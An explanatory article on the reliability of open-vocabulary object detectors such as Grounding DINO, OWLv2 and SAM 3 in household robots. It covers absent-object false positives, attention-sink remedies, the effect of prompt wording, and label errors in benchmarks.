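# The reliability of open-vocabulary object detectors in embodied agents

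## What is an open-vocabulary detector, and what do robots ask of it?

An open-vocabulary object detector is a model that takes an image and a text prompt, such as "person" or "gas bottle", and returns the regions of the image that it matches to the prompt. Earlier detectors work from a fixed list of classes. One built for the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, can find cats and chairs but not gas bottles. An open-vocabulary detector needs no such list because it compares regions of the image with the text itself. Some researchers write "open-set" or "open-world" detection instead, and *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2023) treats all three as names for the same task.

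Open-vocabulary detectors appeal to people who build robots because an ordinary kitchen contains more kinds of object than any fixed list covers. A robot is one sort of embodied agent, a system that perceives and acts through a physical or simulated body. Embodied agents use these detectors to find objects, confirm that a step of a task has succeeded and check for hazards. The agents then move, grasp objects or switch things on in response to the output, so it matters what they can infer about the room from a returned region, a score or an empty result.

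### Boxes, scores and thresholds

A prompt may name one class or several. For each match, the detector returns a box, a label taken from the prompt and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The box is a rectangle defined by the pixel coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners. Some models also return a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object.

The documentation page *Grounding DINO*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gives an example in which the detector receives a photograph of two cats and a prompt naming "a cat" and "a remote control". The detector returns two boxes, both labelled "a cat". The right-hand box runs roughly from pixel (345, 23) to pixel (637, 374) and has a score of 0.468, while the left-hand box has a score of 0.426. The detector returns no box for the remote control.

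The program in this example discards every region that scores below 0.4, a cut-off called the threshold. The empty answer could therefore mean that the photograph contains no remote control or that it contains one that scored below 0.4, and the output doesn't show which. Raising the threshold to 0.45 would also remove the left-hand cat from the program's count.

Hugging Face's *OWLv2* runs a different detector on the same photograph. Its box for the right-hand cat goes from about (342, 23) to (642, 371), nearly the same rectangle. Such agreement is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Here the boxes share about 101,800 square pixels and cover about 105,400 in total, so the IoU is 0.97. The scores agree much less well. OWLv2 gives the right-hand cat 0.614 and the left-hand cat 0.665, so the two models rank the cats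 in opposite orders. The prompts differ a little (OWLv2's is "a photo of a cat"), but a score of 0.45 need not mean the same thing in different detectors.

Benchmarks count a reported box as correct if its IoU with a box drawn by a human annotator reaches some minimum, often 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that the detector found. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision. To avoid choosing one threshold, researchers summarise precision over all levels of recall in a single number, average precision (AP).

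Suppose the detector had also mistaken a cushion for a cat, with a score of 0.45. In order of score, from highest to lowest, the first report is correct, so precision is 1 and recall is one half. The second is the cushion, and the third is the other cat, which brings recall to 1 and precision to two thirds. Averaging the precision at the two points where recall rose gives an AP of about 0.83. If the cushion had scored 0.30, below both cats, AP would have stayed at 1. Papers usually multiply AP by 100 and add a subscript or suffix for the IoU requirement, so AP50 means AP with a minimum IoU of 0.5. COCO's main AP figure is an average over minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95. On that measure, Liu and colleagues report 52.5 for Grounding DINO trained without COCO images.

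Two kinds of error matter most to a robot. In a miss, the detector fails to report a prompted object that is in the image, which lowers recall. In an absent-object false positive, it reports a prompted object that is not in the image. This lowers specificity, the share of absent objects for which the detector correctly returns nothing. A high AP does not guarantee high specificity, as the low-scoring cushion suggests.

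### From a word to an outline: Grounded SAM

*Grounded SAM* (2024), a paper from the International Digital Economy Academy, combines two existing models. Grounding DINO turns text into boxes, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) turns each box into a mask. The paper gives two reasons for splitting the job. Boxes take less work to annotate than masks, so more good training data exists for them, and drawing a mask inside a known box is easier than drawing one from a phrase alone.

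Grounding DINO first encodes the text prompt and the image separately. A text encoder splits the prompt into at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). An image encoder produces vectors for patches of the image at several scales, typically more than 10,000 in all.

The next stage has six layers, and in each one the image and text vectors exchange information through an operation called cross-attention. By the end of this stage, the vector for a patch of kitchen floor depends partly on the words in the prompt.

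The model then has to choose where to look more closely. If xᵢ is the vector for image patch i and tⱼ the vector for text token j, each patch receives the value

sᵢ = maxⱼ (xᵢ · tⱼ),

which is its similarity to whichever token fits it best. The 900 patches with the highest values become candidate regions, which papers often call object queries. This is a ranking, with no minimum that a patch has to reach. A kitchen with no child in it supplies 900 candidates for "child", just as a nursery does.

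Six further layers use both the image and the text to refine the candidates and adjust each box. The model then compares every candidate with every token of the prompt, which gives a separate score for each word. The model discards candidates only after this scoring. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe two cut-offs in the guide to the *Grounding DINO* code. The model keeps a box if its highest score for any word exceeds the box threshold, and labels it with the words whose scores exceed the text threshold. With the prompt "two dogs with a stick", a box around one animal might therefore be labelled only "dogs".

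The guide's example sets the box threshold at 0.35 and the text threshold at 0.25. Hugging Face's version of the same model defaults to 0.25 for both, while its cat example uses 0.4 and 0.3. A region that scores 0.3 is therefore reported as an object under Hugging Face's defaults but discarded under the guide's settings, even if the model and scene are the same. Applying these thresholds is also the only step at which the detector can return an empty result.

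Each surviving box and the image go to SAM, which returns the outline of whatever fills the box. Its developers trained it on over 11 million images with 1.1 billion masks, and its outlines are often very good. The combined system's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of object. *Grounded SAM* reports a mean AP of 48.7 over 25 image collections, ranging from 8.4 on parts of houses to 84.5 on chickens.

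A clean outline is not a sign that the system has recognised the object, because SAM never receives the prompt in this pipeline. *Grounded SAM* notes that SAM cannot identify the objects it masks from arbitrary text. In *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) show Grounding DINO detecting a "tractor" with high confidence in a photograph of a golden retriever. If that box were passed to SAM, the result would probably be a clean outline of the dog, labelled "tractor".

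Evidence supports a label to the extent that it is more likely when the label is right than when it is wrong. SAM can outline a coat on a chair about as readily as a child on a chair, so a neat mask should not make the robot any surer of "child" than it was after seeing the box. Combined with depth measurements, the mask does give the object's approximate size, and a height of 20 centimetres would be good reason to doubt the label "child", even if the mask's edges were perfect.

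### Where text and image meet

Grounding DINO mixes text and image before it scores any region. Ruis and colleagues call this early fusion, as opposed to late interaction, in which a model encodes text and image separately and compares them only at the end. Of the eight detectors they tested, they class GLIP, OmDet-Turbo, Grounding DINO, MM-Grounding DINO and LLMDet as early fusion, and YOLO-World, OV-DINO and OWLv2 as late interaction. Early-fusion models also differ in how much they mix the two. According to Liu and colleagues, GLIP mixes text and image at one stage, while Grounding DINO does so at three: when it enhances the features, selects candidates and refines those candidates.

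Google's open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 builds on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP normally pools its image vectors into one summary of the whole picture. OWLv2 removes that step and attaches two small modules to each vector, one to predict a box and one to predict what the box contains. A text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the score measures how similar that vector is to the region's. As Hugging Face explains, OWLv2 also estimates whether a region contains any object, regardless of the prompt.

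An image region in OWLv2 has the same vector whether the prompt is "child" or "kettle", and adding "kettle" to the list of prompts does not change the score for "child". In an early-fusion model, the prompt alters the image vectors before the model compares them with the text vectors. Ruis and colleagues attribute a high rate of false positives for absent objects to this mixing of text and image.

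Early fusion persists because it has advantages over late interaction. A robot may need to find "the cup to the left of the sink", and Ruis and colleagues consider late interaction poorly suited to such descriptions, which depend on how the words relate to one another and to the scene. They also credit early fusion with better generalisation to new combinations of concepts. Whether these advantages justify the design depends on the prompts, because a robot that is only prompted with "person" gains little from a model that can parse a sentence.

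SAM 3, a single model that Meta released in November 2025, takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", or an example region from an image, and returns a mask for every match. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a fusion encoder that conditions the image features on the prompt before the model scores any candidates. The model therefore fits the definition of early fusion, though it was not among the eight detectors that Ruis and colleagues tested. A separate presence score estimates whether the prompted concept appears anywhere in the image. SAM 3 is not designed for long descriptions or questions that require reasoning. For these, developers can pair it with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to break the request into noun phrases.

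SAM 3 computes its masks from features that already include information from the prompt, so the argument about SAM's missing text input does not directly apply to it. Even so, the model's estimate of what an object is comes from the score, not from how sharply the mask traces the object's edge. In video, SAM 3 searches each frame for new objects while a tracker carries earlier masks forward, so a mask on the current frame may depend partly on a detection from some frames ago.

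As of early December 2026, the newest release in this line appears to be SAM 3.1, from March 27, 2026. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) presents it as a drop-in replacement for SAM 3 that tracks up to 16 objects in a single pass and doubles the speed on videos with a moderate number of objects, from 16 to 32 frames per second on one H100 processor. The update concerns tracking, so tests of SAM 3 on single images probably still apply to it. Grounding DINO also has a successor, *Grounding DINO 1.5* (2024), but Ruis and colleagues describe the later models in that series as closed source, so the 2023 original is still the one a robotics group can download and inspect. Users can also download SAM 3's weights if they accept Meta's conditions and share their contact details.

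### Three requests to one detector

Suppose a parent asks a household robot to check for a child near the stove. The robot prompts its detector with "child" and uses depth measurements to work out which objects are near each other. It can use the same prompt for quite different requests.

The question "Where is the child?" implies that a child is in view. The simplest way to answer it is to take the region with the highest score, however low that score is. Liu and colleagues use this rule when they test Grounding DINO on referring expressions, which are descriptions that pick out one object in a picture. The rule is sensible when the object is known to be there, but in a kitchen without a child it still returns a region, perhaps the coat on the back of a chair. For this question, the dangerous error is a wrong region, because a robot that mistakes the coat for the child may keep its camera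 on the chair while a real child walks up to the stove from the other side.

The question "Is the child there?" does not presume that the object is present. Suppose a robot is allowed to light the stove only once the child is sitting on the sofa across the room. It points its camera at the sofa and counts any "child" box above the threshold as a yes. The more dangerous error is an absent-object false positive, in which the detector labels a cushion as a child and the robot lights the stove while the child is standing beside it. A miss only causes a delay. Checks that a step has succeeded work the same way, since a robot that wrongly detects the cup on the shelf will move on to the next step and leave the cup where it fell.

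The question "Is the area around the stove free of children?" reverses which error is worse. The robot now acts when the detector finds nothing, so a miss is dangerous, while a false positive, such as a coat mistaken for a child, only makes the robot wait until the coat is gone. This question is also much harder for the detector to answer reliably. One correct detection is enough to establish that a child is present, but an empty result directly shows only that no candidate scored above the threshold. It establishes that no child is present only if the camera had the whole area in view and the detector would have reported any child there, including one half hidden by the counter or the robot's own arm.

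The wording of a request does not always show which of these the robot is making. "Is there a child near the stove?" sounds like a request for confirmation, but if the robot lights the burner when the answer is "no", it is a request for an all-clear. The more serious error is the one that lets the robot go ahead when it should not.

No single threshold suits both kinds of request. A high threshold helps when the robot acts on a detection, because the detector mistakes fewer cushions for the target. But it is dangerous when the robot acts because nothing was detected, since the detector also misses more children, just as it missed the left-hand cat when the threshold rose from 0.4 to 0.45. Most software still comes with a single default threshold, which is unrelated to what the robot will do next.

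The objects a detector must find can change while the robot is moving. *Language as Cost* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a navigation system in which a vision-language model, GPT-4o, lists possible hazards in the camera image, such as a wet floor or a door that someone might open. A smaller model gives each hazard an "anxiety score" from one to three. Grounded Edge SAM, a faster relative of Grounded SAM, then locates the listed objects in the live image, and the system combines the masks with depth data to mark areas on the robot's map that it should try to avoid. Each round with the vision-language models takes about four seconds, during which the detector keeps searching new frames for the objects on the old list.

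When the list is fresh, the detector mainly has to locate the hazard, since the vision-language model has just named it from an image. A few seconds later, the robot may have turned a corner or a person on the list may have walked away, so the same prompt may name an object that is no longer in view. If a child runs in just after the model has made its list, "child" is not in the prompt, and even a perfect detector will return no mask for the child until the next list arrives. The system's separate obstacle map, built from depth images in real time, can still register a solid body in the way, but it does not identify it as a child.

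## How often do detectors report objects that are not there, and why?

A robot that searches for the objects on an old list will sometimes prompt its detector with the name of something no longer in view. Standard benchmarks hardly test this case. Nearly every photograph in COCO contains at least one labelled object, and the usual test prompts the detector with all 80 class names at once, so the prompt for a photograph of a dog includes "dog". Labelling the dog "sheep" would still count as an error, but having the correct name available makes that error less likely. A good COCO score is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would respond to the same photograph if the prompt were only "sheep".

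Scoring on LVIS, a collection with 1,203 classes, can also leave false reports uncounted. Annotators cannot check every photograph for every class, so they confirm that some classes are present in a given photograph and that some others are absent. The standard scoring ignores reports of any class they did not check. On 1,000 LVIS photographs, *The Cost of Omission* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 78,189 reports that covered an object whose own name was missing from the prompt. Almost 99% of those reports used a class that nobody had checked in that photograph, so they would not affect the LVIS score, although a few of the labels may be defensible.

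Ruis and colleagues point out that common training software drops photographs without labelled objects, so detectors may also be trained on few empty scenes.

### Older detectors with nothing to find

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested seven detectors from 2021 to 2023 on the 4,952 photographs in COCO's validation set that contain labelled objects. Each detector processed every photograph twice, first with a prompt listing all 80 classes and then with one listing only the classes that annotators had not found in that photograph. Every box returned in the second run therefore counted as an error, which Miller and colleagues call an open-set error.

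The detectors produced between 112,923 and 1,485,600 open-set errors, or roughly 23 to 300 per photograph. These totals overstate the risk to a robot because Miller and colleagues applied no minimum score, whereas a robot with a threshold of 0.4 would ignore a box that scored 0.02. ViLD and OV-DETR returned exactly 300 boxes per photograph, and Detic and CORA exactly 100, which suggests that they filled their output limits.

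No threshold separated the errors well from the correct detections. A threshold low enough to keep 95% of the correct boxes from the ordinary test also let in so many open-set errors that at best 22% of the accepted boxes were right. Raising the threshold until 95% of the accepted boxes were right discarded more than half of the correct ones. These figures assume one absent-only prompt for every ordinary prompt. If a robot spent most of the day looking at rooms without its target, a larger share of its accepted boxes would be wrong.

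Detection accuracy did not predict how well a detector separated correct detections from open-set errors. ViLD had the highest AP50 of the seven detectors, 46.4, but the poorest separation.

### One absent class at a time

Ruis and colleagues built a stricter test for newer detectors, including Grounding DINO. For each photograph, they prompted the detector with one LVIS class at a time, using classes that annotators had confirmed as present or absent. They calculated AP as usual from the boxes for present classes and counted any box for an absent class as a false positive.

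The false-positive rate in this test is the average number of false boxes per absent-class prompt, which names something that is not in the photograph. The rate can therefore exceed 1. At a threshold of 0.25, LLMDet-B, an early-fusion detector from 2025, has a rate of 2.4. A rate of 0.75 could come from three false boxes in each of a quarter of the images, so it does not necessarily mean a false positive in 75% of images, which is how Ruis and colleagues describe it.

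To link the false-positive rate to accuracy, Ruis and colleagues raise the threshold until the rate falls to a chosen level, such as 0.01. They then discard every box for a present class that scores below that threshold and calculate AP from the remaining boxes. The result shows how much accuracy a detector retains when few false positives are allowed. In the table below, AP runs from 0 to 1, so 0.396 is equivalent to 39.6 in other papers. The letters after the names indicate model size.

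| Detector | Design | AP with no limit on false positives | AP at a rate of 0.05 | AP at a rate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO-T | early fusion | 0.396 | 0.098 | 0.037 |
| LLMDet-B | early fusion | 0.466 | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| GLIP-T | early fusion | 0.333 | 0.180 | 0.116 |
| OmDet-Turbo | early fusion | 0.228 | 0.075 | 0.035 |
| OV-DINO-T | late interaction | 0.349 | 0.316 | 0.274 |
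| YOLO-World-L | late interaction | 0.245 | 0.238 | 0.189 |

Grounding DINO-T has a higher standard AP than OV-DINO-T. But when false boxes are limited to one per 100 prompts for absent classes, Grounding DINO-T loses about nine tenths of its AP, while OV-DINO-T loses about a fifth. Even that limit is not especially strict for a robot, because one that looks for a child once a second in an empty kitchen would still get a false "child" box every 100 seconds on average, assuming the kitchen is as hard for the detector as the LVIS photographs.

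When a prompt names an absent object, its wording seems to have little effect on the false-positive rate. Ruis and colleagues compared 57 LVIS classes that also occur in COCO with the remaining 1,146, most of them rarer, and both groups averaged 2.3 false positives per class per image. Entire irrelevant phrases also produced boxes. The contents of the image had more influence. Photographs with more medium-sized and large objects tended to have more false positives, though the correlation was moderate (r = 0.34). A plausible explanation is that the detector finds real objects and labels them with the only name it was given.

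Results from forest photographs partly support this reading. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors with the prompt "person" on 4,400 images that contained no people, mostly pictures of clothes, bags and other belongings on the forest floor. At a threshold of 0.25, Grounding DINO returned 3,977 "person" boxes, and 74% of them closely overlapped one of the belongings. GLIP returned 89,942, about 20 per image, but 71% of these touched no labelled object.

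OWLv2 returned no "person" boxes on the same images. This result by itself doesn't show that late interaction is better, because a detector that gives low scores to everything would also return none, and it would miss people when they were there. The comparison by Ruis and colleagues is fairer in this respect because it gives each detector its own threshold and counts the correct detections lost at that threshold.

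### Attention weights have to sum to one

Ruis and colleagues trace the problem to the way cross-attention works. In an early-fusion detector, each image patch uses it to collect information from the words in the prompt. The model computes a match value ℓⱼ between the patch and each word j, and turns these values into weights:

wⱼ = exp(ℓⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

It then adds the weighted sum of the word vectors, Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, to the patch's own vector. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one, so the patch always receives something from the words, though it can receive more from one than from another.

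Suppose a detector is given a photograph of a dog on a lawn and the prompt "tractor". A patch of grass matches "tractor" badly, with a value of −3, but because the prompt contains no other word, the weight is exp(−3) / exp(−3) = 1, the same as for a perfect match. This also holds for the patches that show the dog. Every patch therefore receives the full "tractor" vector, and when the model later compares its candidate regions with the word, they all resemble it to some degree.

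Now add the word "grass" to the prompt, and suppose that it matches the grass patch with a value of 2. The weight on "tractor" in that patch drops from 1 to 0.007, and "grass" takes the rest. A patch of dog fur matches neither word, say with −3 for both, so each gets a weight of 0.5. (Text encoders usually add marker tokens to a prompt, so the weights in a real detector are less tidy.)

The false tractor usually disappears when the prompt also names something in the picture, such as grass, even though the dog's patches still absorb some of the "tractor" vector. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a later stage of the model sets its scores by comparing how much information about each class the different patches have absorbed. The grass patches would then hold the strongest signal, and "tractor" would score lower. Adding the name of a second absent object, such as "kettle", does not help, because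 the model divides the weight between two wrong names and still gives a high score to whichever leaves the stronger signal.

Training may explain why the model has no better way to handle an absent word. If every training picture contains something that the prompt names, the model only has to learn to keep irrelevant words weaker than the relevant one, not weak in absolute terms. This explanation fits the behaviour, but Ruis and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and did not retrain a detector to test it.

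### Giving the attention somewhere else to go

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little meaning. According to *SAGE* (2026), researchers first identified attention sinks in large language models, where the first tokens of a text receive a disproportionate share of attention because the attention weights must sum to one.

Ruis and colleagues use the same effect as a remedy. They append meaningless tokens, called sinks, to the prompt and treat them as extra classes. If a sink has a match value of 0 with every patch in the example above, it takes 95% of the weight and leaves "tractor" with 5%. The program discards any candidate region that matches a sink better than it matches any real class, so the sinks act as a "none of the above" option. The method needs no retraining and only a few lines of code. Zhang and colleagues found that 24 sinks added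 27 milliseconds to the 557 that a large version of Grounding DINO took per image.

With sinks, LLMDet-B's AP at a false-positive rate of 0.01 rises from 0.047 to 0.222, while Grounding DINO-T's rises only from 0.037 to 0.073. At that rate, the strictest they report, Grounding DINO-T with sinks keeps only a fifth of its AP, whereas OV-DINO-T without sinks keeps nearly four fifths. These results support a more modest claim than Ruis and colleagues make when they write that almost all background false positives disappear.

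The sinks also suppress some correct detections, because objects that the detector had found with a low score can fall below the threshold. This happened to one of several bicycles in an example photograph. With no limit on false positives, Grounding DINO-T's AP falls from 0.396 to 0.359, although LLMDet-B's rises from 0.466 to 0.499. Fewer false alarms would not justify more missed detections in a robot that lights a stove when it finds no child.

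The best sink differs by detector and has to be found by testing. Random vectors worked best for Grounding DINO, the average of all word vectors for GLIP, and the characters "[()]" for LLMDet. A trial on 64 photographs was enough to predict which sinks would do well on LVIS. Ruis and colleagues also tried learning the sinks from data, which brought no improvement. They then tried switching off the attention components that responded most to absent classes, but this helped less than the sinks did and harmed correct detections more.

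In most of the remaining errors, the detector confuses similar things. It labels a Labrador as a cocker spaniel, for example, or an ordinary pumpkin as a jack-o'-lantern. Late-interaction detectors make the same mistakes. Sinks can stop a detector from labeling a dog as a tractor, but there is little reason to expect them to stop it from labeling a large doll as a child.

Zhang and colleagues tested sinks independently on 5,000 COCO photographs, counting every report with a score above 0.05. Most robots would use a much higher threshold, so the figures below are useful mainly for comparing conditions.

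| Share of images with at least one false report | Without sinks | With 24 sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO-L, one absent class | 94.4% | 22.9% |
| Grounding DINO-L, eight absent classes | 99.3% | 79.5% |
| LLMDet-L, one absent class | 97.3% | 78.4% |
| LLMDet-L, eight absent classes | 100% | 99.0% |

The weak result for LLMDet-L may be partly because Zhang and colleagues used the average word vector as the sink, which Ruis and colleagues had found unsuitable for LLMDet. The drop from one absent class to eight is harder to dismiss. Even with the better-suited detector, a robot that prompts for a long list of hazards, all of them absent, would get a false report from most images at this threshold.

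### How strong is the case against early fusion?

Ruis and colleagues name the fusion layers as the root cause of the false positives. Part of their evidence is the contrast between the two designs, but the detectors they compare also differ in training data and in many other ways. Keeping text and image separate also does not guarantee good performance. Miller and colleagues describe their seven older detectors as comparing region vectors with text vectors, and none of the seven separated open-set errors well.

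Training also seems to matter. Ruis and colleagues adapted POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects appear in COCO photographs, to measure detection. On this version, Grounding DINO-T keeps just over half of its AP (0.293 out of 0.546) at a false-positive rate of 0.01, compared with less than a tenth on LVIS. Both benchmarks use COCO photographs, and the detector's fusion layers are the same in both tests. Ruis and colleagues attribute the difference to the detector's training on COCO. If they are right, early fusion makes these errors possible but not inevitable.

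Their second piece of evidence is a set of attention maps from LLMDet's first fusion layer. Given a golden retriever and the prompt "tractor", nearly all the image patches attend to "tractor". When sinks are added to the prompt, the attention moves to them. The maps are a good illustration, but the first observation is almost guaranteed, because the only word in a prompt has to receive most of the weight whether or not the detector reports a tractor.

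The sinks themselves are better evidence because adding them is an experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested sinks that can influence the image features but can never be the winning label. With a single absent class in the prompt, such as "tractor", that class was the only possible label, yet the share of images with a false report fell from 94.4% to 22.9% for Grounding DINO-L. The sinks must therefore have lowered the score of the absent class itself, since they could not have taken over regions once labelled "tractor" for the program to delete.

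This still doesn't locate the fault, since the sinks pass through the text encoder and every later stage. To find it, Zhang and colleagues ran a more targeted experiment on 587 labelled objects. They hid each object's own name from the image features at one stage of the detector at a time, without changing the list of labels the detector could report. As a control, they hid the name of an absent class instead. They counted how often a wrong label replaced the object's correct one.

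In Grounding DINO-L, hiding the object's name from the late layers that refine the candidates raised the share of such takeovers by 15.8 percentage points more than the control did. At the earlier stage, where text and image features first mix, the difference was 1.2 points, which is compatible with no effect. Hiding the name also affected GLIP mainly in its last fusion layers, although GLIP's attention to the name peaked earlier. Maps of a first fusion layer may therefore show the wrong part of the network, at least for these two detectors. The experiment tested prompts missing one correct name, and the results might differ for prompts that name only absent things.

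YOLO-World doesn't fit fully into either of the two designs. It does well in the table as a late-interaction detector, but text does alter its image features. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, hiding an object's name raised takeovers in YOLO-World by 12.8 points, while OWLv2's features did not change at all. A detector can evidently mix some text and image information and still report few false positives.

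Zhang and colleagues also show why the amount of attention is an incomplete explanation. Let A be what a patch or candidate region collects from the original prompt, and Ā the average contribution of some added tokens that attract a share m of the attention. The region now collects (1 − m)A + mĀ, a change of m(Ā − A). If the vector g describes how the score for "tractor" responds to small changes in what the region collects, the score changes by approximately

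m(g · Ā − g · A).

The share m sets the size of the change, but the sign depends on the difference in brackets. A sink that attracts 95% of the attention lowers the "tractor" score only if its own vector points less towards "tractor" than the material it displaces. That may be why the choice of sink matters so much. When Zhang and colleagues hid the names of objects from Grounding DINO-L, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the resulting score changes, and the formula consistently ranked them better than attention share alone.

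Fusing text and image features is very probably one cause of the high false-positive rates in detectors such as Grounding DINO. The simple explanation, that an image patch has only one word to attend to, leaves out the direction in which the patch's features change, the later layers and the training data. A cleaner test would be to train the same design twice on the same data, once with a gate that lets the image features ignore the text and once without it. Ruis and colleagues recommend building such a gate into future detectors.

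### Training on more absent objects

An alternative is to train detectors with prompts for objects that are absent from the picture. Grounding DINO's developers added many more of these prompts when training version 1.5, and SAM 3's training includes hard negatives, which are prompts that name something plausible but absent. Ruis and colleagues doubt that the approach can scale, because the possible pairings of pictures and absent things are practically endless. They show that the later, closed Grounding DINO models still make confident mistakes, such as labelling a red panda as Jenga blocks. However, these few examples are hand-picked, so they cannot show how much the extra training reduced the error rate.

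The choice of absent prompts probably matters more than their number. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generating Enhanced Negatives for Training Language-Based Object Detectors* that many detectors learn from captions and treat the other words in a caption as wrong answers for a given box. If the caption is "a boy is playing with his dog", the wrong answer for the dog is "boy", which is easy to reject. Zhao and colleagues used language models to write harder wrong answers, such as "person in blue shirt" for a "person in red shirt". They also used an image generator to repaint the inside of a box so that the original description no longer fitted.

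On OmniLabel, a benchmark of free-form object descriptions, some of which match nothing in the picture, this raised GLIP-T's AP from 19.3 to 22.2. On a subset that focuses on these unmatched descriptions, AP rose from 13.9 to 16.5. The gains are modest, and because AP combines several kinds of error, they do not show how many false reports disappeared.

Much larger reductions are possible when the list of classes is fixed. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned conventional detectors to treat objects that resemble the target classes as background, which reduced false detections on unfamiliar objects by up to 91%. This is manageable for a driving system with a short list of targets, but the developers of an open-vocabulary detector cannot prepare images of look-alikes for every noun that might appear in a prompt.

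Fine-tuning might work well for a robotics team that knows its prompts in advance, since that is closer to the fixed-list case, but in the forest study the benefit did not carry over to a shorter prompt. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors on forest photographs, always with the same six-name prompt. The photographs included thousands of scenes without people, many of which showed belongings. After fine-tuning, Grounding DINO's false "person" boxes fell from 1,467 to about 300 with the six-name prompt, but rose from 3,977 to about 5,200 with "person" alone.

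### When the "absent" object is in the picture

Every measurement of false positives relies on someone having correctly judged that an object is absent. Wu and colleagues examined widely used test images that were supposed to contain none of a detector's target classes, and found that up to 13% of the objects in them did belong to those classes. For example, some images that were supposed to contain no cars did contain them. If an image contains n overlooked targets and the detector finds each with probability α, an average of αn correct detections will be counted as false positives. A better detector has a higher α, so more of its correct detections are counted as errors.

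Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the 500 COCO photographs used in the POPE benchmark. Of the objects listed as absent, 1.7% were visible, often a person in the background or behind glass, and another 4.3% were ambiguous. Listing plausible objects as absent makes the test harder than listing random ones, but those labels are also wrong far more often. The error rate was 0.3% for objects picked at random, 2.6% for objects that are frequent in the whole collection, and 2.2% for objects that often accompany the ones in the picture.

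Correcting the labels slightly reduced false positives for plausible absences in the vision-language models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. For random absences, it nearly doubled them in most models, from 24 to 49 in one case. The main reason for the increase is that 9.3% of the objects labeled as present were not there, such as a "motorcycle" that was really a scooter. After the correction, a model that had been marked correct for reporting the motorcycle had a false positive instead. *DASH* (2025) describes a similar problem with PaliGemma, a vision-language model that answered "yes" for only 137 of 4,500 supposedly absent objects. Rechecking those 137 cases revealed a lot of label noise.

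Errors on this scale cannot explain the 2.4 false boxes per prompt from LLMDet-B or the 20 per image from GLIP, but they matter when the limit on false positives is very low. If 1.7% of the absent labels are wrong, a perfect detector would have a measured false-positive rate of at least 0.017, which is above the strictest test's limit of 0.01. POPE results at that limit therefore partly reflect annotation errors. The LVIS figures should be more trustworthy because annotators explicitly confirmed each absence. A team that wants to show that its robot raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 looks will have to check its "empty" pictures at least that carefully.

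## Does the answer change with the wording of the prompt?

A measured false-alarm rate applies only to the prompt used in the test. In the forest study by Kim and colleagues, Grounding DINO returned fewer than half as many false "person" boxes when the prompt also named five kinds of belongings.

The names in a prompt determine which labels a detector can report. In an early-fusion detector, they also change the image features, so each name can affect every score. Adding "hat" to the list can therefore change the result for "person". Replacing "person" with "hiker" can also change the result, including in late-interaction detectors.

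### The cost of leaving names out

Zhang and colleagues measured how detection changes when a user shortens the list of class names in the prompt. They ran each detector twice on COCO's 5,000 validation photographs, once with all 80 class names and once with eight, chosen without regard to what the photograph contained. They then discarded the first run's reports for the other 72 classes, so that both runs were scored on the same eight. Grounding DINO-L, the large version, reached an AP50 of 72.0 with the long list and 55.8 with the short one. Zhang and colleagues call this loss of 16.2 points the omission cost. The loss was 19.4 points when the prompt contained a single name.

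Many of the errors involve objects whose names are missing from the prompt. In one photograph, Grounding DINO-L labelled a vase "bowl" because the prompt included "bowl" but not "vase". The score was 0.294, enough to pass a threshold of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues call such an error a takeover. With eight names in the prompt, detections for those names covered 52% of the annotated objects from other classes, counting detections with scores above 0.05.

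A benchmark that always prompts with the full list of object names can favour the wrong detector for an agent that prompts with only a few. With 80 names, the early-fusion detector LLMDet-L beats WeDetect, which processes images without text, by 76.0 to 70.9. With eight names, WeDetect wins by 73.1 to 63.6.

The omission loss nearly disappears when the prompt mostly names things in the picture. Zhang and colleagues also took class names from the photographs' captions, and the loss fell to 0.1 points for Grounding DINO-L and 0.6 for LLMDet-L, neither clearly different from zero. A robot looking for a cup it has just seen is close to this case, but one checking an unfamiliar room for a gas bottle is not, because the prompt doesn't name most of what it sees.

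### Why the missing names matter

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a longer list helps only by offering a better label for an object such as the vase. They added names to the short prompt but did not let the detector report them. Adding the names of other objects in the photograph raised Grounding DINO-L's AP50 by 12.4 points, while adding the same number of names of absent objects raised it by only 0.65. For LLMDet-L, the gains were 11.0 and 1.2. Since the detector could not use the extra names as labels, they must have helped by changing the features from which it computes its scores.

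Absent names may have a larger effect when more of them are added. When Zhang and colleagues added eight random names per photograph, Grounding DINO-L's AP50 rose to about 63.9, almost exactly what it reaches with attention sinks, which are meaningless extra tokens that absorb attention. The comparison of present and absent names probably added fewer, since most COCO photographs contain only a handful of classes. Two or three irrelevant names seem to have very little effect, but eight may absorb attention as the sinks do.

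### Supplying the names automatically

Zhang and colleagues use this finding in a remedy they call NoM. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, first picks the eight LVIS names that best fit the photograph. The program then drops any name closely related to one in the user's prompt. The detector processes the image with the remaining names added to the prompt, but scores each region only against the names the user asked for. NoM needs no training and adds about 43 milliseconds per image for Grounding DINO-L.

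The program drops related names because they can lower the score of an object that is actually in the image. In one photograph, a train scored 0.148 when the added names included "bullet train" and other related names, and 0.898 without them.

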